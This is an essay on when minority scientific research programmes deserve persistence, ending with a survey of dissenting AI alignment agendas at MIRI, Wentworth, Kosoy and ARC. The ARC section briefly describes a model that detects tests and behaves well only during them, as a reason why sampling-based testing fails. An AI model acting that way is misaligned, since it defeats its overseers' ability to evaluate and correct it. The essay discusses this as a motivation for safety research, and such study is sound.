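By Langmuir's fifth symptom, every excuse counts against a programme. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought some excuses were legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he held that a research programme has a "hard core" of claims its members will not give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of other assumptions. When a prediction fails, they change the belt and keep the core. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, for example, a follower of Newton looks for another body pulling on it before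 giving up the law of gravitation.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new version predicted facts that neither earlier versions nor rival programmes predicted, and some of those predictions came true. Newton's programme met this standard when Edmond Halley used it to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. A degenerating programme either predicts nothing new or keeps predicting things that do not happen. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised country and afterwards explained why it had happened in Russia.

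Which facts count as new is not always clear. Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar later agreed that a known fact can count if nobody designed the core of the theory to explain it. Einstein's general relativity gets credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long known about. By this rule Wegener might get credit for explaining the Permian ice, since he started from coastlines and fossils. But he assembled most of his case within a few months, so it is hard to tell which facts shaped the theory and which it explained without being designed to.

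A theory with serious faults can still be worth pursuing when the accepted theories have serious faults too. Lakatos compared research programmes with their rivals, and that comparison strengthens the case for continental drift in 1930. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes Reginald Daly complaining in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". In 1926 another American geologist, Chester Longwell, thought that drift in its general form promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas".

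The test has failed at least once. In 1974 a philosopher named Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, the test's inventor, examined rival explanations of why some groups score higher than others on intelligence tests. He judged that the programme based on environmental causes was degenerating in comparison with the one based on heredity. Thirteen years later, the Flynn effect was discovered. Children and grandchildren were scoring far higher than earlier generations of the same families, a change that heredity could not explain. This put the environmental programme ahead by showing that environment can produce large differences in scores, though it did not show what causes every difference between groups.

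Lakatos accepted that degenerating programmes can recover. Paul Feyerabend replied that the test was then useless as advice. If scientists must abandon every degenerating programme, they will abandon some that would have recovered, and if they may carry on regardless, the test rules nothing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no answer from Lakatos beyond a distinction between appraising a programme and advising people what to do. But failed predictions can still be a useful sign, because they can lower the odds that a programme will succeed even when they don't settle whether to abandon it.

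### Agreement, replication and better measurement

Three further signs concern the evidence. If a claim is true, different kinds of evidence should agree, skeptics who try an experiment should sometimes find that it works, and the effect should become clearer as instruments improve. An error may produce any one of these results for a while, but it is less likely to produce all three for long.

Agreement between measurements is persuasive only if they could not all share the same mistake. In the 1960s Soviet chemists announced a new form of water, later called polywater, that formed in narrow quartz tubes. It was 40 per cent denser than ordinary water and had different freezing and boiling points. Laboratories all over the world made it, and the physicist J. D. Bernal called it the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century. The measurements agreed, but all the samples were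 contaminated water, with impurities that Bauer says were below the level chemists could then detect.

A sceptic's change of mind can mislead as well. In the late 1920s a physicist in Alabama named Allison claimed to identify substances in extremely weak solutions by measuring a tiny delay in their effect on polarised light. The chemist G. N. Lewis bet his colleague Wendell Latimer ten dollars that the effect wasn't real. Latimer spent three weeks with Allison, built the apparatus and made it work so well that Lewis paid up. Latimer later reported finding tritium with it, but could never repeat the experiment. In another test, members of a university faculty secretly labelled twenty or thirty solutions, and Allison identified them all. Langmuir, who tells the story, was sure that the effect did not exist but could not explain these results. One success, even under good conditions, is much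 weaker evidence than continued success by other people using the same method.

### The cases scored at their dates

For neural networks and Cyc, the last column of this table shows whether results improved with more computing power or more data, because neither programme claimed to have measured a natural effect.

| Case and date | Langmuir's symptoms | New predictions | Independent evidence | Repeats by sceptics | Better measurement or scale |
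|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 1930 | Mixed: feeble forces, false precision | Mixed: Greenland's "movement" was mostly error | Good: fossils, rock belts and ice | Unclear: critics disputed what the rocks meant | Seemed good, but through error |
| Drift, 1956 | Mostly good | Mixed: magnetic tests had begun | Good: magnetism joined the geology | Mixed: the magnetic researchers had no stake in drift | Mixed: the poles might have moved instead |
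| Ulcers, 1984 | Good | Good: the bacteria inflamed Marshall's stomach | Mixed: strong association, one self-infection | Mixed: an outside laboratory agreed, but trials lay ahead | Good: stains and cultures made the bacteria plain |
| Cold fusion, end of 1989 | Poor | Poor: the expected neutrons were missing | Poor: heat and radiation disagreed | Poor: most groups saw nothing | Poor: careful checks removed signals |
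| Weber, 1973 | Poor: faint, statistical signals | Mixed: he named a source that nobody confirmed | Poor: two detectors, one method | Poor: other groups saw no excess | Poor: new detectors gave no clearer signal |
| Neural networks, 1995 | Little use | Good: they read postcodes and played backgammon | Good: success on unrelated tasks | Good: rivals could run the same method | Mixed: deep networks hardly learned |
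| Cyc, 1995 | Little use | Poor: the promised learning kept slipping | Poor: prototypes came from one team | Unclear: outsiders had no agreed test | Poor: more facts, but no learning |

In 1930, Wegener would have clearly passed only one of the tests in the table. The Greenland surveys also show that a sign can support a correct theory for a bad reason, since an observer in 1930 might have taken their steadily growing distances as evidence for drift.

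The case for continental drift had grown stronger by 1956, although few geologists had noticed. Fano and Macchia write in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties* that even in the middle of the century only a few scientists thought drift worth attention as a working hypothesis. The new magnetic results supporting it did not yet settle the matter. But they came from people who were not trying to rescue Wegener, and they depended on none of his fossils or rock matches, so they were very unlikely to share his mistakes.

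The programmes that won generally look better in the table than those that lost, but this is weaker evidence for the signs than it seems, because anyone who fills in such a table today knows how the cases ended. A supporter of Weber in 1973 would have counted two detectors a thousand kilometres apart as good independent evidence. A supporter of cold fusion would have pointed to the outside reviewers who found signs of excess heat in Utah. Both arguments can be answered, but the answers are easier to find for someone who already knows that the claims failed.

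### How critics and dissenters behave

Judging evidence takes expertise, so outsiders often look at how people behave instead. In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, Alexander suggests that cranks meet violent opposition, while sound contrarians meet something close to boredom. Biologists write whole books against creationism, but he could find few developmental psychologists arguing against Judith Rich Harris, who held that parents have little influence on their children's personalities. He acknowledges that cranks can be ignored too, as astronomers ignore the man behind the eccentric website Time Cube, either because they have never heard of him or because he is not worth refuting.

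Wegener is a much more serious counterexample, because an observer in 1930 who followed Alexander's suggestion would have put him among the cranks. According to the US Geological Survey, critics attacked his theory severely from the start, and leading geologists treated him as a meteorologist meddling in their field. *American Intransigence* traces the final American rejection to a concerted effort by a few people.

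Being ignored is also poor evidence that an idea is right. For *Challenging dominant physics paradigms* (2004), Campanario and Martin wrote to 41 well-qualified scientists, mostly physicists, who reject established theories such as relativity. Only a few reported serious damage to their careers. Campanario and Martin conclude that most challengers are simply ignored, and that ridicule or attack is a sign of some success, which is nearly the reverse of Alexander's suggestion. Their sample left out dissidents who had since won recognition, so it cannot show whether sound ideas are received differently. But they judge from historical cases that dissidents mostly meet the same obstacles whether or not they later prove right.

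Cold fusion shows that an idea's reception is an unstable guide to its merit. In 1989 physicists attacked it loudly, and ten years later most of them ignored it. By Alexander's test it would have become more respectable over that decade, even though it still had no experiment that others could repeat. Critics respond to an idea's fame and to the harm they think it may do, as well as to its faults.

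The biochemist Chris Miller looks for signs in the dissenters themselves. As a doctoral student, he worked for Gilbert Ling, a gifted scientist who was convinced that cell membranes did not exist. In an interview for Brandeis University's *An Epistemology of Scientific Crackpottery*, Miller divides scientific heretics into heroes and crackpots. Both are stubborn and creative, but heroes take in the evidence, while crackpots hold on to their ideas against it. Crackpots also tend to cast themselves as revolutionaries and speak with total certainty, though Miller says no feature identifies them infallibly.

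His heroes include Marshall, Warren and the geneticist Barbara McClintock. McClintock's discovery of genes that move within chromosomes met so much hostility that she stopped publishing on it in 1953, but she kept working. Marshall, whom one sceptic thought a zealot, does not fit the description very well. Lenat was frank about his slim chances with Cyc, but he still failed.

Wegener's critics accused him of the fault that Miller considers most revealing. In 1922 the British geologist Philip Lake wrote that Wegener was advocating a cause and was "blind to every fact and argument that tells against it", according to INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of contemporary reactions. The charge was partly true, since Wegener trusted the Greenland figures, but he had been far more tentative in 1912.

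Miller's distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply before the outcome. A scientist who dismisses a failed experiment may be ignoring evidence or showing judgement, depending on how good the experiment was, so observers who disagree about the experiment will also disagree about the scientist's character. It is more useful to ask whether a dissenter has said in advance which result would count against the research programme, because an outsider can check this without judging anyone's character.

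### From a sign to a likelihood ratio

How much a sign should change the odds that a programme is right depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of right programmes that show the sign divided by the share of wrong programmes that show it. Suppose that 60 per cent of right programmes make successful new predictions and only 20 per cent of wrong ones do. The ratio is 3, so if a programme makes such predictions, its chance of being right rises from, say, 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. If it does not, the relevant ratio is 40 per cent divided by 80 per cent, or one half, and its chance falls to about 2.6 per cent. Such a sign would be useful, but a programme that lacked it could still be right.

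Langmuir drew his symptoms from claims he considered false. These cases can suggest how often wrong programmes have the symptoms, but not how often right ones do, so they supply only one of the two rates in the ratio. Bauer's examples of good science with the same symptoms show that the rate among right programmes is above zero, but not how high it is.

The six programmes in the table are too few to measure how common a sign is among right programmes or among wrong ones. If a sign appeared in all three vindicated programmes and in none of the other three, the calculated ratio of the two shares would be infinite. But with only three cases on each side, the true share could plausibly be as low as 29 per cent among right programmes and as high as 71 per cent among wrong ones. If so, the sign would count against a programme.

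Hindsight makes this worse, because people choose signs after seeing which programmes won. If a worthless sign appears at random in half of all programmes, it has a 1 in 64 chance of sorting these six perfectly. Someone who considers fifty independent signs of this kind has about a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one that sorts them perfectly and so looks like a lesson of history.

Readers also can't simply multiply the ratios of several signs. Researchers whose experiments other groups cannot repeat are bound to offer more explanations for the failures, so failed replications and excuses tend to occur together. If two signs, each with a ratio of 3, always appeared together, their combined ratio would be 3, not 9. The table's five columns therefore provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

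### What a blind test would need

Historians could measure these ratios by asking experts to score old programmes without knowing how they ended. The choice of programmes must not depend on their outcomes, so the list could again come from one funder's rejected grant applications. For each programme, an assistant would compile papers for and against it, all from before a fixed date, and remove the names. The organisers would choose the signs and set the scoring rules beforehand. Each expert would then score the signs, estimate the chance that the programme was right, and report whether they recognised it.

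The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the number of dossiers. With 50 right programmes and 50 wrong ones, a sign that appeared in 30 of the first group and 10 of the second would have an estimated ratio of 3, with a plausible range from about 1.6 to 5.5, which is enough to show that the sign is useful but not exactly how useful.

Finding suitable experts would be harder. Any geologist competent to judge a dossier on continental drift already knows that the continents move, and disguising the dossier enough to hide its subject would also hide the evidence. The organisers could use obscure disputes, or recruit scientists from neighbouring fields, who would have less expertise. They would also have to stop whoever assembles the dossiers from favouring papers that later proved right, perhaps by drawing the papers at random.

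No published test of this kind seems to exist. Bauer notes that Langmuir never tried to show that his symptoms always accompany bad science or are enough to diagnose it. Alexander and Miller also offer their signs as impressions. Researchers could avoid hindsight by scoring today's minority programmes, sealing the scores and waiting for the outcomes, though in a case like continental drift they would have waited half a century.

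## How long to persist: waiting times, costs and stopping

Wegener did well to keep working on continental drift ten years after his first lecture on it, while Lenat would have done better to stop working on Cyc after ten years. Neither could have known the outcome at that point, but both could have judged what to infer from ten years without success and estimated what another ten would require.

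### How long the winners waited

The table gives the waiting times of six vindicated programmes, from the first serious statement of the idea to its acceptance by former opponents.

| Programme | Start | End | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | 1912: Wegener first presented his case | 1967: plate theory followed the magnetic evidence | 55 years |
| Giant Ice Age floods | 1923: Bretz first proposed a catastrophe | About 1970: geologists generally accepted it | 47 years |
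| Messenger RNA as medicine | 1989: Karikó took the idea to Pennsylvania | 2020: regulators approved the Covid vaccines | 31 years |
| Neural networks | 1986: backpropagation became widely known | 2012: the ImageNet result converted rivals | 26 years |
| Chemiosmotic theory | 1961: Mitchell published it in *Nature* | 1973: most specialists accepted its main claim | 12 years |
| Bacterial cause of ulcers | 1983: the first letters to *The Lancet* | 1994: a US panel recommended antimicrobial drugs | 11 years |

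The median is about 28 years, nearly three times Alexander's guess of ten, partly because a long wait helps to make a case famous.

Other reasonable dates would change some of the figures a good deal. Counting neural networks from Rosenblatt's perceptron would give more than fifty years, but until the 1980s hardly anyone knew how to train several layers. Karikó's work is the hardest to assign dates to. Cells treated laboratory-made RNA as foreign and became inflamed, but she and the immunologist Drew Weissman found that chemically altering its bases almost abolished the reaction. They published this in 2005, and by 2010 several companies were developing the method, according to Karolinska Institutet's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2023* (2023). Ending the count in 2010 would give 21 years instead of 31.

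The British biochemist Peter Mitchell had a short wait because his theory was easy to test. Cells store usable energy in a molecule called ATP. Most biochemists expected to find a chemical intermediate that carried energy from the breakdown of food to ATP. Mitchell proposed that the cell pumps protons across a membrane, and that their flow back drives an enzyme that makes ATP. This would work only if protons could not leak through the membrane, which most biochemists thought unlikely.

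Simple equipment was enough to check these claims, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mitchell, Peter Dennis*. André Jagendorf kept chloroplasts (the parts of plant cells that capture light) in the dark and gave them an artificial difference in acidity of the size Mitchell had predicted. The chloroplasts made ATP. By 1968 Mitchell had evidence for all three main parts of his proposal. But he was wrong about how the enzyme that makes ATP works, and he defended his version almost until he died in 1992. Biochemists now accept a mechanism that Paul Boyer proposed.

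J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, waited much longer but did not spend all that time on his theory. In *The Channeled Scablands of the Columbia Plateau* (1923), he described dry channels and basins cut deep into hard basalt in part of Washington State, and concluded that an enormous flood had carved them. Most geologists resisted this conclusion because they believed that slow processes still at work today could explain any landscape.

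Bretz returned to the area every summer until 1931, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Legacy*. He then largely left the subject. Baker writes in *J Harlen Bretz (1882–1981)* that he trusted others to settle the matter once they did the fieldwork. Joseph Pardee identified a plausible source for the water, a glacial lake behind an ice dam in Montana. In the 1950s Bretz and others used data from a federal irrigation project to strengthen the case. Sceptics were especially convinced by the discovery of giant gravel ripples on top of mounds that Bretz had identified as river bars in the 1920s. Vindication took 47 years, but Bretz worked on the theory full-time for only about ten summers.

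The table excludes programmes that are still awaiting vindication, because their waits have no end date. Cold fusion has gone 37 years without vindication, and if its central claim is false it will never be vindicated. Excluding such programmes makes the waits look shorter than they are, because an idea from 1989 can be in the table only if it was vindicated within 37 years. More importantly, the table covers only ideas that were eventually vindicated, and a researcher in the tenth year does not know whether theirs will be.

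### What silent years show

Suppose that a programme is right with probability *p*, and that a right programme has the same chance of succeeding in every year of work. Call this rate *λ*. In a very short time *dt* a right programme succeeds with probability *λdt* and stays silent with probability 1 − *λdt*. Multiplying these chances of silence over *t* years gives e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. A wrong programme is certain to stay silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the programme is right after *t* years without success is

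p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

The first term in the denominator is the chance that the programme is right but has not yet produced a success, and 1 − *p* is the chance that it is wrong. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, use the same rule to study when people should give up a risky option for a safe one. Their examples include academics with a common research agenda.

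The next table starts every programme at 20 per cent.

| Average wait if right | After 5 silent years | After 10 | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 25 years | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| 100 years | 19% | 18% | 16% |

A long wait without confirmation counts more against an idea that is cheap and quick to test, because such an idea, if right, would probably have been confirmed already. A cold fusion experiment took weeks, and dozens of laboratories tried one in 1989, so ten years without a repeatable result counted heavily against the claim. Ten years without proof counted much less against continental drift, because nobody in 1922 had the instruments that eventually settled the question.

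The amount of work done on an idea matters more than the time that has passed. In Cripps and colleagues' model, beliefs do not change while everyone chooses the safe option, because nobody is learning anything about the risky one. If an idea starts with a 20 per cent probability of being right, and five independent groups would each take an average of 25 years to confirm it if it were, their combined average wait is 5 years. A decade without success then lowers the probability to 3 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a single group. If nobody works on the idea, the probability stays at 20 per cent. An advocate can therefore fairly say that fifty years of neglect are not evidence against an idea.

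### Where the calculation goes wrong

Nobody knows *λ* for a real programme. Someone who thinks that average waits of 5 and 25 years are equally likely would put the probability that the programme is right at about 9 per cent after ten years without success. By then, if the programme is right, the average wait is much more likely to be 25 years than 5, so each further year without success is weaker evidence against it.

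The rate can also rise suddenly. A geologist who gave continental drift a 20 per cent chance in 1912 and expected a wait of 25 years would have lowered that chance to about 4 per cent by 1955. Magnetic evidence was then beginning to arrive, and within about a dozen years most geologists had accepted drift. The estimate failed because it assumed a constant rate, which new instruments can change. Anyone using the formula should therefore ask whether and when a better instrument is likely to arrive.

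Some delays have good explanations, but defenders who are free to revise the expected wait can excuse any delay. Suppose they start with an average wait of 5 years. After ten years without results, the probability that they are right has fallen to 3 per cent. They then say that 25 years was always more realistic, which raises the probability to 14 per cent. After 25 years without results, they change the average wait to 100 years, and the probability becomes 16 per cent. By revising the wait each time, they have conceded only a few points, although the programme has produced nothing. The simplest protection is to write down the expected wait at the start, along with the events that would justify extending it.

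Researchers may also improve a method while they wait. Kudinova (2023) modelled a person who can invest in making the risky option better. If she starts with a low estimate, she may become more optimistic even without good news, and she need not eventually quit. The result applies better to neural networks, where a better training procedure can make a previously unsuccessful method work, than to cold fusion, where a better calorimeter cannot make deuterium fuse.

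### What persistence costs

Persistence often damages researchers' careers. Karikó could have avoided her 1995 demotion and a pay cut at the University of Pennsylvania by giving up her research, according to Fortune (2023). She told an interviewer that she had wondered whether she was "not good enough, not smart enough". She stayed, spent more than two decades in junior posts without tenure, and left in 2013 for the German company BioNTech. Although Karikó bore much of the risk, the university has since earned more than 1 billion dollars in royalties from patents on her and Weissman's discoveries, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’* (2023).

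Bretz risked far less, because he had tenure. He had also just become an editor of the *Journal of Geology*, so he could approve his own flood paper, according to Baker (2024), in *J Harlen Bretz and the Cataclysmic Late Pleistocene Mega-Flooding Origin*. Mitchell had private money. His uncle ran one of Europe's largest construction firms, and gifts of its shares paid for a small laboratory in a country house in Cornwall. Such protection helps researchers who are wrong as much as those who are right, so being able to continue is no evidence that a researcher should.

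The sums of money vary widely. Family shares funded Mitchell's laboratory until the mid-1970s, when they no longer covered its costs. Google spent about 10 million dollars on cold fusion, and Cyc used up about 200 million.

A supervisor's persistence also puts students at risk, and they usually know less than the supervisor about the odds of success. A tenured professor can spend ten years on a failed idea and keep a salary, while a doctoral student needs publishable results within a few years. Bretz's students were fairly safe because they learned field geology whether or not there had been a flood. A student whose training is useful only if the supervisor is right takes a much larger risk.

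The largest loss from persisting is probably the work people would otherwise have done, which is hard to see. Cyc took 2,000 person-years, as much time as 500 four-year doctorates. Bretz's career shows unusually clearly what persisting can displace, because he did switch to other work. From 1938 to 1961 he studied caves in 17 American states, Mexico and Bermuda, and Baker credits him with putting the physical study of caves on a firm scientific basis. If he had spent those years defending the flood, geologists might have accepted it a little earlier, but they would have known less about caves.

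By-products, such as the better calorimetry from Google's cold fusion programme, can offset some of the cost. But a funder who wanted those results could have paid for them directly, probably for less than the programme cost, since nobody would have needed to test the fusion claims. Although a famous puzzle can attract money and talented people that a routine measurement cannot, it is still fairer to value by-products at what a funder would have paid for them beforehand than at the cost of the whole programme.

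### One researcher's decade and a whole field's

A low chance of success can justify a few careers without justifying many. Suppose an idea has a 5 per cent chance of being right and, if it is right, a researcher working on it alone would need 25 years on average to succeed. Suppose also that success would be worth as much as 200 researchers produce in a decade of ordinary work.

One researcher who spends ten years on the idea succeeds with probability 0.05 × (1 − e^(−0.4)), or about 1.6 per cent. Multiplying this by the payoff of 200 ordinary decades gives an expected return of 3.3 ordinary decades for the one spent. A second researcher adds only 2.2, because the first may succeed anyway. A third adds 1.5, but a fourth adds slightly less than the one decade he or she spends, so the field should assign three people to the idea.

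Even if all 1,000 researchers in the field joined in, the chance of success could not exceed 5 per cent, because extra people cannot make a false idea true. They would spend 1,000 decades for an expected return of 10. If the prize were ten times as valuable, the best number of researchers would rise only from three to nine. Advocates who say that an idea would matter enormously if true may therefore have a good argument for a small programme but a poor one for a large one. If the chance that the idea was true were 1 per cent instead of 5, the original prize would not justify even one researcher.

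The calculation treats the researchers as independent and leaves out the benefit of succeeding sooner. It also counts only the benefit to the field. The lone researcher has a 98 per cent chance of finishing the decade without success, so persisting may be a very bad bet for that person even if everyone else benefits.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) give a further reason why too few people may take such bets. When everyone can see the results of everyone else's experiments, each person is tempted to wait for others to experiment. This leads to too little experimentation in every equilibrium of the kind they study. The model omits competition to be first, which may lead real scientists to experiment more. Still, the result gives funders a reason to pay a few people to work on unlikely ideas.

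### Deciding when to stop

The same model gives a stopping point for a single researcher. Let *s* be the yearly value of safe, ordinary work, *g* the average yearly value of the risky programme if it is right, and *r* the rate at which the researcher discounts the future. With μ = r/λ, the researcher should stop when the probability that the programme is right falls to

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

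Suppose a researcher gives a programme a 20 per cent chance of being right, in which case it would be worth ten times as much as ordinary work, and discounts future value at 5 per cent a year. If a correct programme takes 25 years on average to produce its first success, the researcher should stop when the probability has fallen to about 6 per cent, after 35 years without one. If the average wait is 5 years, the stopping point is lower, at about 2 per cent, but the probability falls so quickly that the researcher reaches it after 12 years. A researcher who considered only the current year's expected value would stop at 10 per cent in both cases, after 20 years and 4 years respectively. The extra years are worthwhile because, after a success, the researcher would know which option to choose from then on.

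The figures are invented, but they show why a rule such as "give it ten years" cannot suit every programme, and what a researcher has to estimate before starting. Without that estimate, the researcher can always justify another year by pointing to a large possible reward.

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore described that reasoning from experience. She spent years testing for telepathy and other psychic powers, and got a long series of negative results. In *The Elusive Open Mind* she imagined readers asking why she had not given up. Her answer had been that extrasensory perception, if real, could be one of science's most important findings, and that nobody can tell in advance what research will prove useful. Both points remained true after each failure, so they could never give her a reason to stop.

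Blackmore stopped believing in the paranormal long before she stopped researching it, and kept looking for evidence that her new scepticism was wrong. She gave up the research in 2000. In *First Person* (2000), a *New Scientist* column, she described throwing thirty years of papers into a recycling sack while thinking that she might want to read them again.

At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000, a group of physicists bet on whether the Large Hadron Collider would find evidence for supersymmetry within ten years. This theory, which was popular and never a minority programme, predicts a partner for each known kind of particle. In 2011 the side that was winning agreed to add five years, according to the Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016). The extension was fair because construction delays meant that the collider had hardly begun its work by the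 original deadline. The participants could also change sides, but few did.

No supersymmetric particles had appeared by August 2016, and the 20 physicists who had bet on them each owed a bottle of good cognac, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016). Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, conceded a separate 1,000-dollar bet the same month, after a one-year extension, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016). The losers had to admit that a forecast had failed, but they did not have to change research topics. The theory also survived, because the particles might be heavier than physicists had expected, as Science News explained in *Supersymmetry's absence at LHC puzzles physicists*. David Gross, another laureate who had lost a bet on supersymmetry, told young physicists "Don't follow your elders"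 but said he would go on believing in the theory himself.

A test can change a researcher's mind more thoroughly than a deadline can. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter would allow. Most astronomers attribute this to unseen dark matter, but a minority prefer modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), which changes the law of gravity where accelerations are very weak. Indranil Banik, who had worked on MOND, spent six years on a test using wide binaries, pairs of stars that orbit each other at a great distance. The two theories predict different orbital speeds for these stars. Banik (2022) outlined the statistical method in a curriculum vitae in February 2022, more than eight months before he had the result.

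On 5 November 2022 the analysis of wide binary stars favoured Newton's law over MOND by about 20 standard deviations, according to Banik's account in Panda Magazine's *The Death of MOND?*, and he changed sides. His test did not settle the matter for others. The astronomer Kyu-Hyun Chae also studied wide binaries and found evidence for MOND, as Physics World reported, and defenders replied in IAI News' *Cosmology's crisis needs MOND* that the data on these stars are unreliable. Stacy McGaugh had earlier made the opposite switch, from dark matter to MOND, after MOND correctly predicted how fast stars move in galaxies. Each man changed his position after a prediction that could have gone the other way. At least one of them must have switched to the wrong side, so being willing to switch does not guarantee the right answer.

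Any firm stopping rule will end some programmes that are right. A ten-year limit would have stopped Karikó in 1999, six years before her main result. A rule can reduce this risk by giving more time to programmes that achieve specific partial successes. Mitchell would easily have qualified, because he had evidence for each part of his theory within seven years.

Researchers can stop working on an idea without losing what they have learned. Bretz published more than a dozen major papers on the scablands before he moved on, so later geologists could check his maps and descriptions against the ground. When the irrigation project produced new data in the 1950s, Bretz, then in his seventies, went back to work on the flood.

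## What the record says about dissenting alignment agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent years on mathematical research into AI alignment and then moved most of its effort to public policy. Its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time, although nobody had refuted it.

Other groups have kept working on agendas that most alignment researchers do not pursue. The usual approach is to train existing models further, watch what they do and correct what goes wrong. Arb Research estimated in its 2025 review of technical AI safety that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" work on adjusting models' outputs through training, though the figure is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The dissenters think these methods may fail on systems much more capable than people, so they look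 for a theory or proof that would still hold for such systems.

### MIRI's theory of agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, tells this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* to explain why the institute was changing course again.

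From 2013 MIRI concentrated on "agent foundations". Its central claim was that nobody understood agents well enough to build a powerful one safely. Researchers would first have to work out how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself, and how it could keep its goals while rewriting its own code.

The best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner that knows every consequence of its beliefs, which no computer can do. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like market prices, and no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk by trading at those prices. The result is a proven theorem, but it does not show how to align a trained neural network.

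In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research that relied more on engineering. In 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that this push had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the Agent Foundations team. Its members planned to continue as independent researchers.

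Agent foundations made few predictions that experiments could contradict, so MIRI's change of strategy does not refute it. Soares called the later programme a failure, not this one, and MIRI left research partly for lack of time. In a 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks, nine years away. But Bourgon also conceded that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. One colleague disagreed with the new strategy and thought research was still what MIRI did best.

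### Natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism

Two other theoretical agendas have far fewer people. For each, Arb Research names only a handful of researchers, though its lists are not complete.

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions starts from the idea that different minds studying the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. People and machines might both learn the concept "tree", for example, because it summarises a lot about many objects. If this is generally true, researchers could find human concepts inside an AI system. They might then locate the part that holds the system's goal and replace that goal with the user's values, expressed in concepts the system already has.

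If the agenda is right, independently trained systems will share concepts. Researchers can test this today by training two networks on different data and trying to translate between them. Success would support only the agenda's first step. It would not show that "what the user wants" is one of the shared concepts, or that a powerful AI's goal is stored in a replaceable part.

Vanessa Kosoy's agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people want. One component is infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner needs a true description of the world among its hypotheses, but no computer can hold a complete description of a world that includes the computer. In the simplest version of Kosoy's approach, the agent works with a set *K* of probability distributions and chooses the action *a* with the best worst case:

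choose *a* to maximise min over *P* in *K* of E_P[U(a)]

where E_P[U(a)] is the expected value of the action if *P* is correct. Suppose the chance of rain lies somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 whatever happens, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it has an expected value of 8 at best and 4 at worst, so the agent takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who put the chance of rain at exactly 30 per cent would expect 7 from leaving it and would do so.

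So far the agenda has produced mathematics but no competitive AI system. Some sympathetic researchers agree that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agents but doubt that anyone can complete one soon. They also doubt that transparent methods of this kind will match large language models at predicting text.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another non-profit, wants to predict a network's rare behaviour from its internal calculations. Developers usually test a model by running it many times. If the model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. Testing is even less reliable if the model can detect tests and behaves well only during them.

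ARC makes two bets, according to *Returning to ARC*, a mid-2026 statement by its returning executive director. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation that would let someone predict it. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern. The director thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than an even chance.

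Most of the current work concerns the Matching Sampling Principle. It states that for any network design, some estimation method can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design, without assuming that unseen outputs resemble those already seen. An overview on ARC's website, which gives one researcher's own view, illustrates the difference with the problem of estimating the average score of the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

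Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, so the scores add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives an average of 0.04. The other method starts from a reason to expect zero, treats the unchecked numbers as balanced, and divides 40 by a billion. Its answer and the true average are both very close to zero. But the method depends on the scores being unrelated to one another, which mathematicians have not proved. If they are related, ARC expects that someone can find the structure responsible and use it to correct the estimate.

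ARC has applied this approach to simple layered networks. Its algorithm follows statistical summaries of the signals, such as their average and spread, from one layer to the next. On average over networks with random weights, it estimates a network's average output for random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. But training puts structure into the weights, and ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use it. The overview says that good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure "a huge red flag".

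Other parts of the plan are even less developed. ARC hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC has also spent little time recently on defining which behaviour to reward.

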